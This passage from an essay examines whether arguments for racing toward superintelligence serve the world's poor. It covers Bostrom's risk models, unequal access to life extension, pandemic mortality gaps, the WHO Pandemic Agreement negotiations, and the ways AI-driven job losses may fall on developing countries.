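All these calculations assume that a successful launch benefits everyone. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he puts this question outside the scope of his paper. That omission is the most important one for an argument based on the interests of the poor.

The simplest model can easily include a person's chance, a, of getting the treatment. If they would still have 40 years left without it, success gives them 40 + a × (L − 40) years on average, where L is life expectancy with the treatment. If L is 60 years and a is 25%, the average is 45 years, and the acceptable risk falls to 1 − 40/45, or 11%.

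| Chance of getting the treatment | Acceptable risk if it gives 60 years | Acceptable risk if it gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 97% |
| 50% | 20% | 94% |
| 25% | 11% | 89% |
| 10% | 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 25% |

If the benefit of AI is modest, poor access to it removes most of the case for developing AI faster. But if people could live for 1,400 years, even a small chance of doing so would outweigh a large risk, at least for someone who cares only about life expectancy. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much one doubts that such long lives are possible.

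Unequal access can also change who should want the launch sooner. In the timing example, the best wait was 4.1 years for the poor person and 6.7 years for the average person. If the poor person has a 25% chance of access, their best wait rises to 5.6 years. At 10% it rises to 8 years, longer than the average person's.

A commenter in the forum discussion supposed that only the world's 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the launch would still be justified under Bostrom's simplest model if the risk were below about 1 in 80,000. But everyone except the billionaires would bear that risk without gaining any years of life.

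Delay matters as well as price. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed them still didn't have them. A similar lag would be worst for the people whose illness was supposed to justify faster AI. Someone with a life expectancy of five years and a constant risk of death has about a 1 in 7 chance of surviving a ten-year lag.

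Bostrom recognises this problem with other technologies. He told commenters that longevity medicine developed without superintelligence would struggle to make a difference worldwide if the treatments were expensive. He could answer that a superintelligence would make treatments cheap, since it could also improve manufacturing and delivery. That is plausible, but patents, export rules and the choices of whoever controlled the AI could still keep the treatments from poor people.

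The philosopher John Davis, who defends life extension, holds that some people shouldn't be denied it because others can't get it. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that a tax surcharge on "rejuvenated billionaires" would pay for everyone else's treatment. Davis's principle is reasonable for an ordinary medicine, which needn't harm the people who can't afford it, but it is much harder to defend when those people must share a risk of death so that others can have the treatment.

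### Replies to Bostrom

One commenter pointed out that in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrible. Bostrom answered that killing a random group might be morally different from letting technology advance. He added that some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. They would have more reason to object if only the rich received the treatment, because the chances would then be unequal too.

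Another commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. A small concern for future people is therefore enough to undo most of the case for haste. But Bostrom is right that a long pause would burden some people more than others. At the model's death rate, about 24% of people alive today would die during those 11 years, and they would be disproportionately old, sick and poor.

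The writer cousin_it suggested that powerful people might align AI with their own wishes and dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's models contain no outcome worse than death. If such an outcome is at all likely, the powerless have more to lose than their present poverty suggests.

Other critics object that Bostrom measures only the length and quality of people's lives, although people also have preferences about what happens to others. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their elderly parents, which is a reason to develop AI faster. He added that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, and that he was working out what one part of a broader ethical outlook implies.

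In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's stated focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions others may act on. Häggström thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and a person dying of cancer might well answer differently. But his doubt applies to the poor as much as to anyone. Bostrom uses their circumstances to infer what they should want, and doesn't discuss asking for their consent.

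### Help that doesn't require the gamble

Poor people could also live longer if they had the medicine that rich people already have. The gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest countries is more than 25 years, which is larger than the 20 years that superintelligence adds in Bostrom's modest case, and closing it involves no risk of extinction. Medicine alone wouldn't close the gap, because some of it comes from war, hunger and dirty water, but malaria nets already save lives cheaply.

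Using existing medicine better would also weaken the case for a risky launch. If it raised a poor person's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years, the acceptable risk for a 60-year life would fall from 33% to 17%. If it raised life expectancy to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be zero. The limit for a 1,400-year life would hardly change, since no existing medicine can extend life nearly that far.

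A defender of faster AI can reply that rich countries have had decades to share their medicine and haven't done enough, so the poor shouldn't have to wait for them to improve. This is a fair criticism of anyone who proposes a pause and offers the poor nothing in return. But rich countries' failure to share also makes it less likely that they would share medicine invented by superintelligence.

New treatments for ageing might come from ordinary research or more limited AI systems, and Bostrom accepts that such treatments would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. Bostrom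 answered that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that war or a pandemic could devastate the world during the wait.

### Pessimism as a luxury

Some advocates of technology in poorer countries reject pessimism about AI altogether. Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, calls it "a privilege for those who can afford to despair" in *A Tech-Optimist Global South*. In two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms, Arora found people excited about technology rather than afraid of it. Arora describes people facing poverty, corruption and joblessness as "rational optimists" who see AI as a new tool for old problems. In survey figures that Arora cites, 80% of respondents in Indonesia are optimistic about AI's benefits, compared with 39% in the United States, which is consistent with the polls that Abungu and colleagues collected.

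The argument is strongest against well-off people who want to keep useful tools from the poor in order to protect them. Health workers in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, use AI to help interpret low-cost diagnostic tests. In India, AI monsoon forecasts up to 30 days ahead helped 38 million farmers decide what and when to plant. Farmers can lose crops if other people's caution denies them such forecasts.

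However, none of Arora's examples needs superintelligence. A government could halt work on the most powerful systems and still let farmers use AI forecasts. The worst off would also die in an extinction, so fear of it is not a luxury for them.

Jecker and colleagues criticise the focus on extinction, and they also argue that halting or slowing AI development might deprive people of great benefits, which they consider at least as likely as existential catastrophe. Their examples include two antibiotics found with the help of AI, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, which can kill some bacteria that resist other drugs. They suspect that AI ethics has a "negativity bias" that may be Western, and note that a 2023 survey found that people were most nervous about AI in mainly English-speaking countries.

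Arora and Jecker's group gives no figures for its comparison of likelihoods, and the benefit of a new antibiotic is much smaller than the loss from extinction. The group concedes that longtermists could in principle allow limited uses of AI, such as drug discovery, while stopping work on more advanced systems, but objects that it might be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous. If regulators can't tell, a pause might also stop work on drugs that poor people need. But if they can, most of the benefits the group describes could continue during a pause, and the poor would mainly give up the chance of the far longer lives in Bostrom's model.

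## How pandemic deaths fall on rich and poor countries

Critics of the focus on extinction often cite pandemics as a catastrophe that mainly harms poorer people. Records of the 1918 influenza and of COVID-19 largely support this claim. The apparent inequality in deaths depends on which age groups the virus kills and on estimates for countries that don't record deaths.

### A return of the 1918 influenza

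In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) asked how many people a virus like that of 1918 would kill in the modern world. They gathered good death records from 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces. According to NEJM Clinician, they compared death rates in the three pandemic years with rates in the years just before and after. The difference, called excess mortality, doesn't depend on whether doctors diagnosed influenza correctly.

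*Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (CIDRAP News, 2006) reports that excess mortality in the 1918 pandemic ranged from 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar. Income explained about half of the variation, and latitude made no significant difference. A 10% higher income was associated with 9% to 10% lower mortality. If that relationship held across the whole income range, a country with one-tenth the income of another would lose about ten times the share of its population.

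Murray and colleagues then applied the relationship to 2004 incomes and populations and estimated 62 million deaths (range 51 to 81 million), 96% of them in the developing world. That share overstates the inequality a little, because about 85% of the world's people lived there. The projection implies a larger gap between particular places, with about 2.4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa dying, compared with 0.1% of Americans.

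Other experts thought the figures for rich countries were too low. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said they might be "rather optimistic", and warned that nobody knew how such a virus would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV. Michael Osterholm, who directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, said money would not protect rich countries much, because their hospitals had almost no spare capacity and they relied on medicines from abroad. He thought people in poorer countries might cope better with food shortages, since more of them knew how to farm.

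The American health department expected 1.9 million deaths in the United States, over six times the projection's 297,000. The objections therefore weaken the claim that rich countries would escape lightly. But even if people in every rich country died at that higher rate, about 90% of the deaths would still be in developing countries.

Poorer countries also have younger populations, and according to NEJM Clinician, people under 45 would account for 86% of the projected deaths. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, so one might have expected it to kill fewer people in those countries.

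### Who died of COVID-19

*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, 2.74 times the number that countries had reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). More than half were in countries the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. One of these, India, had about 4.7 million, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.5 million. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

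Middle-income countries had the most excess deaths relative to population during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled results for 79 countries, found 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* ranks central and eastern Europe and central Asia highest among regions, with 270 per 100,000, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean, with 199.

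These crude rates can hide how dangerous the virus was in a young country. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people, and everyone catches a virus that kills 3% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. If 20% of people in the first country are over 65, it has 64,000 deaths. If only 3% of people in the second country are over 65, it should have about 14,000 deaths. Suppose it has 30,000 instead. Its crude death rate is less than half the first country's, but its people were about twice as likely to die as expected for their ages.

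Figures for older people alone reduce this problem. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (an analysis of WHO data) found that lower-middle-income countries had 52% of the world's excess deaths among people aged 60 and over. Their annual excess death rate in this age group was 1,039 per 100,000, which implies that they had about 300 million people aged 60 and over, less than a third of the world's total. The excess death rate among older people was therefore about two and a half times as high in these countries as elsewhere.

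Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, adjusted for age directly and found that richer countries had lower excess mortality. The rank correlation between income and excess mortality was −0.69, where −1 would mean that ranking countries by income exactly reverses their ranking by mortality. But Madden could include only countries that publish frequent death counts, which leaves out the poorest.

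The biggest gap in the evidence is in the poorest countries. Only six of the 47 countries in WHO's Africa region had national monthly death counts for the pandemic. Msemburi and colleagues had to predict deaths in the others, using a model that included whether a country had a high income. Their estimates for countries without data are therefore partly based on an assumed link between income and death, which a critic might want to prove. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that deaths were only 8% above normal in the Africa region, compared with 22% in the Americas, but describe their sub-Saharan figures as the least robust.

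Income wasn't decisive either. Bulgaria, a member of the European Union, had the highest excess death rate in the world in 2020 and 2021. It could buy vaccines through the EU, but many Bulgarians refused them.

### Why poorer people were more likely to die

In 1918 no country had an influenza vaccine, antibiotics or ventilators, so the gap in death rates between rich and poor must have had other causes. Murray and colleagues suggest nutrition, existing illness, nursing care and conditions in poor communities. Crowding is one such condition, since someone who shares a room with five relatives can't isolate.

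Hospitals mattered more in 2020. Many COVID-19 patients needed oxygen, and families in Peru queued for hours to refill cylinders. About twice as many people as normal died in Peru over the two years. When hospitals fill up, people also die of other conditions. Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) quotes WHO attributing part of the rise in 2021 to such indirect deaths. Msemburi and colleagues thought the virus itself caused most of the excess deaths in many countries, because places that kept infections low had few extra deaths.

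People who can't afford to lose income find it harder to avoid infection. A street vendor who stays home may have nothing to eat by the end of the week, and a government with large debts can't easily borrow to pay millions of vendors to stay home. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. Excess mortality figures exclude most of this damage because they count only deaths.

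Vaccines then reached rich countries first. The table gives the approximate share of people who had received at least one dose.

| Date | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2021 | 50% | 1% |
| End of 2021 | 75% | 9% |
| End of 2022 | 80% | 25% |

The timing of deaths is consistent with this gap. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that emerging economies had higher excess mortality than advanced ones in 2020 and 2021, most clearly in 2021, but found no consistent difference from 2022. However, 2021 was also the year of the Delta variant, which hit India before most countries could have vaccinated many people, so the pattern can't show how many deaths were due to late vaccines.

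Eco-Business' *Can pandemic pact avert Covid chaos in next crisis?* mentions a study estimating that national stockpiling of vaccines could have caused more than 1 million deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021, as WHO had urged. But even 1 million is only about a tenth of the excess deaths in 2021. Fairer supply would not have prevented most of those deaths, so hospitals and incomes need at least as much attention as vaccine hoarding.

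Rich countries were not the only ones to hoard vaccines. India, the main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme for vaccinating poorer countries, stopped most exports during its Delta wave. Few governments would let vaccines leave the country while their own citizens were dying, so poorer countries wanted a binding agreement before the next pandemic.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* reported that the United States, which had announced that it would leave WHO, took no part. Article 12 contains the main promise to poorer countries. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable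 prices. Distribution would depend on need.

Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A 20% share would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX delivered by the end of that year. At two doses per person, that would have covered about a quarter of the people in low- and lower-middle-income countries, a large improvement but still far from equal access.

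None of this is in force. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and 60 must then ratify the agreement. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). As of September they hadn't settled which pathogens it should cover, although the two sides were moving closer (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round of talks in November, they still aimed to have it ready for May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

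The main dispute is over what a country can demand in return for sharing a dangerous virus. Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences, and a poor country that hands them over without conditions may have nothing left to bargain with. The Africa Group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, and wants manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union prefers to work through existing laboratories and databases. Along with other industrialised countries, it warns that strict contracts at the earliest stage of research could slow that research down. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience".

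Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that controlling pathogens gives poorer countries much power, because a company can often get the same virus elsewhere. Love would instead impose the duty to share when governments authorise and buy the finished products, which would be easier to enforce and wouldn't hold up research. But the governments with the largest markets have the most power over sales, so poorer countries would depend on rich ones to impose the duty on their own companies. Pakistan also argued in November that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share more quickly if they can see what they get back.

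These disagreements are about control of biological material and the obligations of drug companies. Concern about AI has no visible part in the delay.

### Whether extinction-minded funders neglect pandemics

People who worry about extinction also worry about pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, by the economists Noy and Uher (2022), lists high-mortality pandemics and misaligned AI among four risks that could cause near-extinction. Most of Shulman and Thornley's proposed spending is on biological threats, and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long funded both biosecurity and malaria nets.

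A narrower and more plausible complaint is that funders who want to prevent extinction have a reason to prefer defending against engineered pathogens, which might kill billions, over fighting diseases that kill a steady number of poor people every year. Tuberculosis, for example, has killed people for thousands of years but does not threaten human survival.

The table compares average yearly deaths. The influenza figure is based on one pandemic like that of 1918 per century. The engineered pandemic figure is based on Ord's 3% chance per century and a toll of 5 billion deaths, which matches Shulman and Thornley's threshold.

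| Cause | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, at present | about 1.2 million |
| Malaria, at present | about 600,000 |
| Influenza like that of 1918 | 620,000 |
| Engineered pandemic, using Ord's estimate | 1.5 million |
| Engineered pandemic, if the risk is a tenth as large | 150,000 |

On Ord's estimate, engineered pandemics deserve at least as much concern as tuberculosis, even if future people are given no weight. If the estimate is ten times too high, engineered pandemics deserve less concern than malaria. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, but malaria and tuberculosis are killing people now, nearly all of them in poorer countries. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would want strong evidence before moving money from fighting these diseases to preventing engineered pandemics.

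Looking only at recent deaths would also be a mistake. COVID-19 was the world's leading cause of death in 2021 but dropped out of the top ten in 2023 (Anderson, 2026, *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*). A health ministry that set its priorities by this list would stop preparing for pandemics between outbreaks, when preparation is possible.

Funders could avoid some of the conflict by choosing measures that serve both aims.

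| Measure | Against an extreme pandemic | Against diseases that kill every year |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance for new pathogens | Gives earlier warning | Can also track known diseases such as cholera and polio |
| Better ventilation | Slows any airborne pathogen | Reduces tuberculosis and influenza |
| Fast vaccine development and more factories | Shortens the wait for protection | Could supply vaccines for neglected diseases |
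| Shelters for a few survivors | May prevent extinction | No use |
| Malaria nets | No use | Among the cheapest ways to save lives |
| Treatment for tuberculosis | Little use, apart from its clinics and laboratories | Prevents deaths and further infections |

The overlap between reducing extinction risk and protecting poor countries depends on where the money is spent. Better ventilation would slow an engineered virus in London offices or in a crowded clinic in Malawi, but improving the offices does nothing for the clinic. Testing sewage for pathogens works best in cities with sewers, so a programme that starts where testing is easiest will miss many of the poorest places. A vaccine factory in Senegal would probably protect West Africans sooner than an equally large one in Belgium, because Belgium's neighbours might claim the first doses.

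Surveillance can leave poorer countries worse off. Scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and rich countries responded by banning flights from the region. An early-warning network helps everyone, but without an agreement like the one under negotiation, the country that reports an outbreak may bear the economic cost and wait longest for the vaccine.

### AI and engineered pathogens

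AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely by giving more people the knowledge to cause one. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with additional safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skills. AI can also help defenders detect outbreaks and design vaccines, so its overall effect is uncertain.

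The dangers of AI may reach people in poor countries before the benefits do. A virus can cross the world in weeks, but a vaccine has to be manufactured, bought and cleared for export. Even if AI cut the time needed to design a vaccine to a few days, people in rich countries could still get it months before people in poor ones.

A pandemic's severity would affect who is least protected. If an engineered virus killed 50 million people, the pattern of 1918 and 2021 suggests that most of the deaths would be in countries with crowded homes and few hospital beds. If it killed billions, the fragile supply chains Osterholm warned about would matter more, and wealth would protect people less.

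## How job losses from AI may fall on poorer countries

Critics of the focus on extinction also argue that AI will take jobs from people in poorer countries, as Singh and Vale do about Philippine call centres. The evidence for this is less settled than the evidence about pandemics, because most studies estimate which jobs AI could affect and few count the jobs already lost. So far, AI seems to have displaced more workers in rich countries. Poorer countries may still have more to lose, since the jobs most at risk are among the best available there.

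### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

A job is exposed to AI if AI could do, or help with, a substantial share of its tasks. Displacement happens only when an employer stops paying someone to do the job. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which customer-support agents got 15% more done with an AI assistant. At that rate, a call centre with 1,000 agents could handle the same calls with about 870. But if the lower cost brought in 15% more calls, it would still need all 1,000. The same exposure can therefore lead to 130 lost jobs or none.

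In *Disruption without Dividend?*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) estimate jobs' exposure to AI in 135 countries. Their index scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, using a survey of workers, expert judgment and AI models. An occupation counts as at risk of automation if nearly all its tasks score high. If only some do, AI is more likely to help the worker, who is still needed for the rest.

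The International Monetary Fund (IMF) makes a similar distinction in slides (2024) that separate the exposed jobs AI would probably complement from those it might replace. The National's *AI to affect about one in four jobs globally, IMF says* (2024) gives the IMF's estimates of total exposure. The World Bank published its own estimates of both the complementary and replacement effects in August, with *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

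| Share of jobs | Source | Rich countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to generative AI | Gmyrek and colleagues | 32% | | 15% |
| Exposed to AI, on a broader measure | The National, citing the IMF | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| Exposed, and AI is less likely to complement the worker | IMF | 33% | 24% | 18% |
| At risk of automation by generative AI | World Bank | 14.2% | 4.5% (with low-income) | 4.5% (with middle-income) |
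| Could become meaningfully more productive | World Bank | 18.7% | 16.2% (with low-income) | 16.2% (with middle-income) |

The 18% for low-income countries comes from Global Issues' *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026), which describes it as the share of jobs "lost to AI". That is a misreading, because the figure matches the IMF's category of exposed jobs with low complementarity, and the IMF did not predict that all of those jobs would disappear.

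Poorer countries look less exposed to AI mainly because more of their people farm, trade or do manual work. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed. Even these low estimates of exposure may be too high, because they assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues checked this assumption against skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do much less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich ones.

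However, a low percentage can still mean many jobs. Developing countries have about 80% of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. If about 3.6 billion people have jobs worldwide, the 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in poorer countries comes to roughly 130 million, compared with about 100 million in rich countries.

### Good jobs with few replacements

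Gmyrek and colleagues describe the position of poorer countries as "small buffer, big bottlenecks". AI could harm workers in these countries before it benefits them. Office workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, even in poor countries, so a lack of connections won't protect them for long. Many of the people AI could help don't have internet access. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online. Shop assistants could use AI to manage stock or answer customers, but only 4.3% of them in Guinea-Bissau have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland.

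A foreign client can also automate a job without the worker's employer adopting AI. If an American bank switches its helpline to an AI system, the call centre in Manila that ran the helpline loses the contract, even if Philippine firms are slow to adopt AI. Low local adoption therefore protects clerks who serve local customers much better than those who serve foreign ones.

The people most likely to lose their jobs are rarely the poorest. About a third of college graduates' jobs are exposed to AI in both rich and poor countries, while subsistence farming is hardly exposed. This is a problem for critics who present displacement as a harm to the worst off. A prioritarian would care more about the farmer than about a software engineer in Bengaluru, though the engineer's wages may support a whole family.

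The stronger complaint is about people who don't yet have such jobs. Clerical work gave many people in today's rich countries, especially women, a way into secure employment. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI removes this route before poorer countries have reached it. In Kenya, computing, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but contributed 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. The World Bank is also concerned about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which export services and are in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25% in some countries.

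### A country that sells cheap labour

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how AI could make the world richer and some whole countries poorer. In their model, a poor country has workers but no capital (machines, software and, in this model, skills). It exports goods made with cheap labour and uses the money to buy what it consumes. World output depends on capital K and labour L:

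output = K^α × L^(1−α)

Owners of capital receive a share α of the income and workers receive the rest. An invention that lets capital do more of the work raises α.

Suppose there are two units of capital for each unit of labour, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output grows by about 7%, but workers' share falls from 60% to 50%. The table assumes that the poor country has half the world's workers and the rich country has the other half and all the capital.

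| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 107.2 |
| Poor country's income | 30 | 26.8 |
| Rich country's income | 70 | 80.4 |

The poor country loses 11% of its income although its people work as hard as before. Workers in the rich country take the same cut in wages, but their government can compensate them by taxing the owners of capital, whom the poor country lacks. The rich country could pay the poor country 3.2 to make up its loss and still be 7.2 better off, but as Korinek and Stiglitz point out, no global system exists for making such payments.

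One example is a country that exports textiles and imports food. If its people already live close to subsistence, lower export earnings could leave them hungry.

The result can reverse over time. Higher returns encourage people to build more capital, which makes workers more productive. In the example, if capital grew until its return fell back to its original level, wages would be about 20% higher than at the start. But this would take 80% more capital, and families who need food now can't wait for that growth. Korinek and Stiglitz add that the gains may never reach unskilled workers if something else is scarce, such as land, natural resources or advanced skills, because the gains could go to its owners instead.

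They also fear that AI will prevent poorer countries from growing rich the way South Korea and other East Asian countries did. Those countries began by exporting simple goods made with cheap labour, then used the income and experience to make more complex ones. If robots in rich countries make the simple goods more cheaply, poorer countries can't start this way. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested exporting services instead, including call-centre work and labelling images for AI systems, but warned that services a company can outsource may also be easy to automate.

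That warning now looks more important than their textile example. They wrote before ChatGPT, and generative AI has so far been much better at office work than at sewing. Factory jobs may be at risk later. In a World Bank scenario where AI can also do manual work well, more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed by 2035, compared with a quarter if progress is moderate.

Automating an exported service also moves the tax base abroad. Suppose an American bank pays a Philippine call centre $10 million a year, which goes to Philippine wages, rents and taxes. If the bank replaces the call centre with an American developer's AI system for $2 million, the bank keeps $8 million and the developer gets the rest. The Philippine government can't tax the new transaction because the buyer and seller are both abroad. It loses revenue just when more of its citizens need help, and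 social insurance in developing countries generally covers few people.

### Hiring in the outsourcing countries

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the United States. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed workers of the same age. They put the gap at 19% in August 2026, though they found no widespread displacement. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed occupations that AI doesn't complement.

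The World Bank compared online job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily replace fell clearly in rich countries. The effect in poorer countries was much smaller and not statistically significant. But many jobs in poorer countries are never advertised online, and losses in the few countries that export services may not show up in an average over dozens of countries.

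South Asia shows signs of such losses. Among 196,202 firms in the region, those with more jobs exposed to AI cut their job advertisements by 1.6% relative to those with fewer. The decline was larger in the local branches of multinational companies than in firms with only domestic business, which fits the idea that foreign employers can automate jobs remotely. Monthly advertisements for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%. Fewer advertisements don't mean that workers were dismissed, but they matter to graduates looking for a first job.

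India's largest computing companies have slowed their hiring but haven't collapsed. The top five added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, about 1% of their combined workforce, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But figures from the staffing firm Xpheno, reported the day before by the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), show headcount at major Indian technology companies falling 3% in 2026. The two counts may cover different companies, jobs or months. They don't suggest mass unemployment, but they are also unlike the years when these companies hired graduates in huge numbers. The ratings agency Crisil expects little net hiring this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

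HCLTech, one of the five, had 3,292 (1.4%) fewer employees at the end of June than three months earlier. Its quarterly profit was 20.3% higher than a year before, and its board approved 35 billion rupees for AI data centres, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). An outsourcing company's owners can therefore prosper while its workforce shrinks, though one quarter at one company isn't enough to show that AI caused the decline in staff.

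AI is also changing what these companies can charge. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts and that more contracts now tie fees to results instead of hours worked. When the same workers bring in less from foreign clients, a country can lose export income before it loses many jobs, and headcounts don't capture that loss.

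Employment is easier to track at India's big companies, which publish their headcounts every quarter, than in Philippine call centres or among Kenyan freelancers. The World Bank puts employment in Philippine outsourcing at about 1.3 million, and describes call-centre agents who already get suggested answers from AI while they talk to American bank customers. Many Kenyans find foreign clients through online freelance platforms. A study cited by Gmyrek and colleagues found that postings on such platforms for writing, coding and similar work fell by 21% relative to postings for more manual tasks. This suggests a risk to Kenyan freelancers, but the figure does not measure job losses in Kenya.

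### Cheap expertise for people who have none

The counterargument is that poorer countries have more work for experts than experts to do it. In a village without a doctor, AI can do part of a doctor's job without displacing one. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that AI has "thrown developing economies a lifeline", and that small, cheap tools could bring better medical care, schooling and farming advice to millions of people.

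Some of these tools have done well in trials. Rori teaches mathematics by text message and costs about $5 per student to run. In a randomised trial in Ghana, it raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning. In Kenya, a service called PROMPTS sends messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions in Swahili. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often. The trial tested the whole service, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from AI.

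For other tools, the evidence is about accuracy. An Indian app that analyses coughs flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. A phone app called Nuru recognised diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. Neither result shows that more patients recovered or that farmers earned more. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Tools can also fail outside the laboratory. A screening system for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics.

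A Kenyan trial of an AI mentor for small businesses is a warning that AI can widen inequality even among people with equal access to it. Owners who were already doing well asked the mentor for specific advice and improved their results. Those who were struggling tended to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit their business, and they did worse.

Korinek and Stiglitz also think AI could help farmers and improve health care. The hopeful and gloomy accounts can both be true because they concern different people. A Ghanaian pupil's mathematics lessons don't replace a Manila agent's wages, though the lessons may matter more to someone who gives priority to the worst off, since the pupil is probably poorer. But the market may not supply tools for people who can't pay for them, or in languages with few paying users. Governments and donors would have to fund many of these tools, which will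 be harder for a country that loses export income.

### Divergence between countries

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. In *The Next Great Divergence*, it notes that incomes barely differed between regions in 1800, but that by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived much longer. It warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the gap again because countries start from such unequal positions.

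In some rich countries two in three people use AI, while in many low-income countries only about 5% do. According to an overview of the UNDP report, nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, but so do most of the world's people. Lack of suitable work doesn't explain most of the gap in usage rates. The World Bank calculates that jobs in high-income countries are about 3 times as exposed to AI as those in low-income countries, but that internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT.

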